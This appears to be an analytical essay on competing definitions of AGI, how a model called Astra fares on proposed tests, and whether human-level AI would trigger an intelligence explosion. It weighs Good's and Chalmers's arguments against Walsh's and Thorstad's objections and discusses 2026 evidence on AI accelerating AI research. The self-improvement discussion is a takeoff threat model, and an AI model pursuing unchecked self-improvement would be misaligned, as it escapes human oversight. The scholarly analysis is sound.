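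TechSpot describes AGI as AI that does a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter standard. They listed ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social understanding, and suggested that an AGI should at least match the median adult in all ten. Kahn reports that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI in financial terms, as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

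| Definition | Position in late 2026 | Verdict on the forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad range of intellectual tasks, as well as a person | Met, if "broad" does not mean "every" | Right already | 0.09 |
| The median adult's level in all ten faculties | Not met; models are still weak at learning from experience | Open until the end of 2027 | 0.09 or 0.49 |
| $100 billion in actual profits | OpenAI did not expect to break even until 2030 | Almost certainly wrong | 0.49 |

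The same forecast, judged against the same machines, has an error more than five times as large under the financial definition as under the loosest one. A forecaster who never chose a definition can also pick whichever one makes the forecast look most accurate afterwards.

Two definitions built on similar lists of abilities can still lead to different conclusions. In 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also divided intelligence into ten areas, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an overall score of 57 percent of a well-educated adult's abilities. Because strengths can make up for weaknesses in an overall score, a system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would average 90 percent. That sounds close to human level, but the system would fail the rule that an AGI must match people in every faculty.

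### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. Goertzel, who leads the society, also runs two rival AI ventures, TrueAGI and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, TechRadar reports. He therefore has a commercial reason to want OpenAI's claim to fail. Still, the society's starting point, that no test of AGI is generally accepted, is uncontroversial. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test.

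The table covers the main tests on the society's list. The verdicts on the Turing and Lovelace tests come from the society. The other entries follow from Astra's published results and what each test involves.

| Proposed test | What the machine has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass as a person in conversation | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot account for | From earlier GPT models only |
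| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to computer-generated environments | Indirect, from ARC-AGI-3 |
| Nilsson's Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Partial, from office and computer tasks |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve new problems with the objects in a room | Needs a body, or a simulated room |
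| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Needs a robot |
| Robot Student Test | Earn a university degree as a student does | Needs a robot |

Astra is far more capable than GPT-4.5, which passed the five-minute Turing test, so Astra could probably pass it too. This is not certain, because much of GPT-4.5's success came from adopting a persona, and a later model might do worse if its developers had trained it to be open about being an AI.

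Any large neural network may pass the Lovelace Test too easily. Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues devised the test to detect originality, and a program passes if its designers cannot explain how it produced its output. Designers could usually explain what their programs did at the time, but the engineers who build a language model cannot trace most of its sentences back to its design, whether the sentences are original or dull.

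The physical tests matter only to people whose definition of AGI includes physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. Astra fails this test, but so would a paralysed mathematician, so failure is little evidence about mental ability. Success would be more informative, because the machine would have to find its way around a kitchen it had never seen.

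The society also warned against combining the achievements of several machines. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped put it into a form a computer could check. Anyone who credits Astra with both jobs is judging several OpenAI models together, but most definitions of AGI describe a single system.

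### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the case for Astra rests on ARC-AGI-3, and its two scores on that test differ because of what the model can remember. A harness is software that shows the model the state of each game and passes its moves back. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra had to rely on the notes it chose to write and keep. With the provider adapter, OpenAI's system also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so the model could keep using them.

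ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5 percent at the low setting to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7 percent, even with reasoning switched off. The two famous scores come from different settings, but the comparison is similar when both harnesses use the maximum setting, with 62.7 percent for the standard harness and 98.6 percent for the adapter. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter. Without its earlier reasoning, Astra probably spent much of its effort rediscovering what it had already worked out.

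ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were just thinking. About 500 members of the public had tried the games. On 96 percent of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median for people who finished the level. This result counts against ARC Prize's prediction that people would keep their advantage in learning from few attempts.

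ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation, none of which is true of running a shop. A high score shows that Astra can learn one kind of unfamiliar task efficiently, but ARC Prize's definition requires this and much more.

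*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) agreed that the score was impressive but no proof of AGI. Marcus was delighted that Astra had described the games in a compact notation of symbols and rules, because he has long argued that AI needs such models of the world. The notation suggests that symbols are useful. But Astra devised it without help, which also suggests that a trained network can produce symbolic descriptions its engineers never supplied. As Marcus acknowledges, outsiders know too little about how Astra works to say how reliable this ability is.

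### The Marcus–Brundage tasks and ordinary work

Marcus prefers a test that he agreed with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks and treated success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence:

- Follow a new film, and a new novel, well enough to answer questions about the plot and the characters' motives (two tasks).
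- Write short biographies without inventions, and persuasive legal briefs without imaginary cases (two tasks).
- Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check (three tasks).
- With little or no human help, write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize (three tasks).

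*On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes Marcus as saying in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Astra's results bear on two of them, since it had solved unfamiliar games and helped to formalise a long proof. But solving ARC-AGI-3's small games falls well short of mastering almost any commercial video game, and helping to formalise one proof does not show that Astra could formalise every proof.

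Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection, because only seven tasks do not involve a major prize. A machine that completes eight must do at least one piece of work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Very few people have done that, and hardly anyone could also write flawless software and legal briefs. A machine could therefore fail this test and still do more kinds of mental work than any living person. The test works well for settling the bet, but it is too hard to use as the threshold for human-level intelligence.

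Ordinary jobs are a fairer standard but harder to measure. A model's time horizon reflects only the kinds of tasks researchers have collected. A model that can do several hours of programming may still fail at a half-hour task of another kind. An 80 percent time horizon also allows one failure in five attempts, which few employers would accept in payroll. If the longest task in a collection takes a day, the results cannot show whether a model could complete a month-long task.

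Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Most of the tasks in planning a wedding are short, such as phoning a caterer or changing a seating plan. But the job runs for months, the couple change their minds, and the planner has to remember in August what the bride's mother said in March.

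### The November claims

That essay responded to the strongest new evidence since Astra's release. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Armstrong and colleagues had used this problem as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

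Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. The proof is much firmer evidence than a benchmark score, because the problem had not been solved before and so its answer could not have leaked.

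Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he did not name the model he meant. Yann LeCun replied, as he often has, that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions and that robots still could not match an untrained eight-year-old. His examples are a good reply to the claim that machines surpass people at everything, but they don't address purely mental work.

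Mental work provides better evidence against Musk's claim. Superintelligence has to extend to nearly every field, and the proof concerns only one. The proof was also a joint achievement by humans and AI. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) declared that a threshold had clearly been crossed, but added that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. In the same week, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that AI systems remained remarkably bad at writing, even though OpenAI and Google had released newer models since Astra.

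Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should work on anything that people can definitely test. If so, they will help most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, and least with tasks such as writing a eulogy or settling a quarrel between colleagues. The proof therefore makes little difference to the forecast of AGI by 2027 under Google DeepMind's definition. To qualify, a machine must at least match the median adult in all ten faculties, and mathematics was already one of the models' greatest strengths.

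## Whether human-level machines would set off an intelligence explosion

A human-level machine would lead to a singularity in Good's sense only if it could help build a better machine, which could then help build one better still. Someone can therefore believe that AGI has arrived and still deny that an explosion will follow. Several critics accept that machines may reach or pass human level but doubt that progress would then keep getting faster.

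### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. His argument for the explosion has two steps. First, because design is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than they can. Second, those machines could design better ones in turn, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first step implies that if people designed the first such machine, it could design something better than itself. The second step needs more support, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount, keeping the whole series below a ceiling, or each improvement might take longer than the one before.

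Chalmers tried to fill the gap in 2010. His version has three premises, each with the condition "absent defeaters":

1. **Equivalence:** before long, there will be AI of at least human level.
2. **Extension:** soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. **Amplification:** soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

By "soon after" he means within decades, so a climb from human level to superintelligence that took forty years could satisfy his argument.

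Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people trying to produce it should be able to do so much faster.

The extension premise requires people to make the first human-level machine by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the method to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar drawback, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and so far it has been. Developers have repeatedly made better language models with more data, larger networks and new training methods, though this does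 not show how much room for improvement will remain at human level.

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th improvement brings intelligence to more than 100 times its starting level. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

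Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He answers that small differences in ability can have large effects, and compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. He also points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

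His argument does not require a single scale of intelligence either, only an ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If the link is weak, programming could improve explosively without a similar improvement in skill at settling a war or running a hospital.

Chalmers thought that deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation was more likely to stop an explosion than any technical obstacle. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent human-level machines, because a foreign power might then build them first.

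### Walsh's objections

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. But he thought its intelligence would probably not grow exponentially, and that people might have to program much of it themselves.

Walsh argues that skill at a task is different from the ability to get better at learning tasks, and he considers this one of his strongest objections. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped them to improve neural networks. Human researchers had made those improvements, slowly. Walsh argues that people, too, can learn a new skill far more easily than they can improve their general ability to learn.

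The comparison with people is weak, because people cannot redesign their brains, whereas engineers can change any part of a program and test the result. The evidence about machines has also changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises AI companies' published tests of their own models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on problems that involve making AI code more efficient, but the models often failed at complex debugging. A general-purpose model can therefore do some of the work of improving AI, which a speech recogniser could not.

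Walsh's objection about diminishing returns is harder to answer. He observes that AI methods often bring quick gains at first and then become very difficult to improve. If each gain were half the size of the one before, a machine could improve itself forever and still never double its original intelligence. Chalmers's example of Turing does not rule this out. But the outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink, and Walsh does not show that they would shrink this quickly.

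Walsh also sees no reason why growth should take off at human-level intelligence. He is right that the human level is not special in itself, but human researchers currently do most of the work of improving AI, so a machine that could replace them would greatly increase the amount of research. As Loosemore and Goertzel argued, the threshold for takeoff depends on skill at AI research rather than on human-level ability in general.

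Like Vinge, Walsh doubts that speed alone would be enough, since a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that a machine might think better than people, by using more powerful mental representations, as well as up to a million times faster. That is a reasonable answer for a machine that is already as good as a human researcher, because a researcher, unlike the dog, would probably discover something if given a thousand years to think.

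Two of Walsh's arguments are that physical laws must limit any machine and that some problems stay out of reach however fast computers become. He accepts that people need not be close to the limit of intelligence, but sees little reason to assume that the limit is far above them. These arguments are strongest against the idea of endless growth in intelligence, which few people expect. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) recalls that he had made similar arguments a year before Walsh. He had also considered the evidence for an explosion, and he leans towards thinking one will happen.

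### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is many times greater than a person's. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, because accelerating growth often slows down. In 1960, for example, researchers published a model in which world population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

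The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed an equally steep curve for machine intelligence. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad accepts many of the improvements Bostrom describes, such as simplifying a copied brain so that it runs faster, or giving a machine a larger library to learn from. But he argues that each would bring quick gains only for a while.

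Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that using machines as researchers would not solve this problem, because they too would be left with the harder discoveries.

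This is good evidence that each improvement in AI will take more work than the last. Improvements may not come more slowly, though, because machine researchers could also do more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate even as each step requires more effort, if research capacity grows fast enough.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because a process can go only as fast as its slowest part. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The usual reply is that clever machines would find ways around a bottleneck, as Loosemore and Goertzel argued about slow experiments. Machines might get around any one bottleneck, but a rapid explosion would require them to overcome all the important ones quickly. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection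 to an explosion that takes days or months, but a weaker objection to one that takes decades.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in computer players' ratings.

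The chess example is less damaging than it looks, because ratings are on a logarithmic scale. A 400-point lead means a player can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, whether the two are beginners or masters. Each additional 400 points therefore multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so when a rating rises steadily, those odds grow exponentially. Walsh and Chalmers both noted that, for measures of intelligence in general, the same improvement can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Measuring growth in AI's ability to do AI research avoids some of this difficulty, because researchers can compare the time and computing power that two systems need to produce the same improvement.

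### A simple model of the feedback

A small model shows when machine researchers would outrun the growing difficulty of research. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing, and let R be research effort. Software improves at the rate

dS/dt = c · S^(1−b) · R^a

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures the returns to effort. If a is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and if a is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a given effort always improves software by the same percentage. If b is greater than 0, the percentage falls as software gets better.

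Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. The percentage growth rate then varies as

S^(a−b)

and each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. If a is greater than b, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and growth accelerates. If b is greater than a, growth slows down. This is Sandberg's growth equation again, with φ equal to 1 + a − b.

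The table starts each case with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| | a − b = 0.2 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |
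| Infinitely many doublings | 93 months | Never | Never |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart after two years, but one leads to infinite growth before the end of the eighth year and another keeps slowing down. Software cannot become infinitely good, so the model must fail before month 93. Even the slowing case produces a roughly thousandfold improvement in about twenty years, which is fast compared with most technologies.

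The times also depend on how long the first doubling takes. Goertzel expects better software to bring at most a hundredfold gain in his six to twelve months. Even with a − b at 0.2, achieving that gain within a year would require a first doubling in about two and a half months.

Thorstad's example of computer chips looks different in this model. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort accompanied about five doublings of the number of transistors, so *a* is roughly five times *b*. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly enough that growth would have accelerated if research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors. Research effort did not rise that fast because chips could not do the research. The comparison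 also does not show how close chips now are to their physical limits.

#### What the model leaves out

In the model, research needs only researchers. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. If a company has ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, many will be waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

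Some work also has to happen in order. A new model must finish training before it can help with the next one, so doubling times cannot keep shrinking forever. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell. According to the report's title, limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after machines have taken over research.

The exponents a and b may also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI than others, which could cause a "growth spurt" that soon ends. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI cuts the computation for one by a factor of a thousand but cannot improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of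 its capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

Better software for AI research may not bring equal progress elsewhere. A computer can quickly check whether a change makes training cheaper, but not whether a piece of advice was wise. AI might therefore improve rapidly at designing algorithms while its wider usefulness grew much more slowly. This would be an example of the weak link between abilities that Chalmers describes.

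Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. The stock of chips can grow, because more capable AI earns more money and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. This second feedback loop could speed up progress even if a were slightly smaller than b, though it would work more slowly because factories take years to build.

### The evidence of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. For algorithmic progress to accelerate by itself, the product of three quantities has to be greater than 1:

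- the return to research, which corresponds to a/b in the simple model
- the effect of more capable AI on research effort
- the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities.

They set the return to research at 1, because both research effort and the efficiency of algorithms seem to have tripled each year. To measure capabilities, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Judging by past data, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to that score. The feedback would sustain itself only if those seven points roughly tripled the productivity of AI research, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

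Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent a point since the first coding agents, which would not quite double productivity. The feedback is therefore about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be. A feedback of that strength can still speed up progress considerably. If outside inputs kept growing as before and the other figures stayed constant, algorithms would eventually improve

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

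times as fast as they would without AI's help. But the pace would then level off instead of rising further.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms have improved, and the table shows how the threshold changes when only that rate varies.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
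|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% | No |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | No |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

With the highest estimate, the acceleration would already be sustaining itself. But the return to research could also be lower than 1, and the threshold higher than 15 percent, if research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed and algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

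#### Self-reported figures

The 9 percent figure comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. Most of the other evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research also comes from companies that sell AI or people who use it.

| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of technical workers with AI | 1.4 to 2 times higher | The workers, in a survey by the research organisation METR |
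| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times higher | Anthropic, from self-reports |
| Code accepted per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times more | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | 80% | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used for internal coding by AI | 100 times higher in six months | OpenAI |

Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the productivity gains hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear. People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. Counting lines of code avoids that problem, but an AI may write longer code than a person would, and coding is only part of research.

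The figures for code and productivity are easier to reconcile than they seem. If engineers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that half eight times faster, their work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

which is within the range of METR's survey. The half is only an illustration, but Anthropic has described the same effect in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. This supports Thorstad's objection for now. It would stop doing so if AI could review code reliably enough for people to stop checking it.

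Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several well-known researchers have said that such agents can contribute to advanced research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, a large early gain is poor evidence of what will follow, because progress will slow once the agents have made the advances within their reach. It will speed up again only if those advances help people build more capable agents.

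#### What would show an explosion under way

Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which METR (2026) found people using in incompatible ways. Some apply it to any use of AI to improve AI. Others require faster-than-exponential growth or a process that needs no people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write entire files. This change and Altman's claim that the singularity has begun both fit the loosest definition, but neither is evidence of an explosion in Good's sense.

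*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a growing share of AI in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement. A company could have AI write all its code and improve its models no faster than before, if coding had not been what limited its progress. *From Grind to Grasp* proposes a more demanding test, in which each system must help produce a successor that can make the next improvement of similar size with less work. For example, if one model needs 100 hours to make training 5 percent cheaper and its successor needs 80 hours to save another 5 percent, the feedback is working, but it counts as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one system to the next.

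No published figures yet show a series of this kind. In METR's note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. The feedback also seems to be getting stronger, so a product that is below 1 today could exceed 1 with later models.

AI companies could settle part of this question with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing,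 or both. If doubling the researchers alone would make little difference, a large supply of AI systems doing research would not set off an explosion until the companies had more chips.
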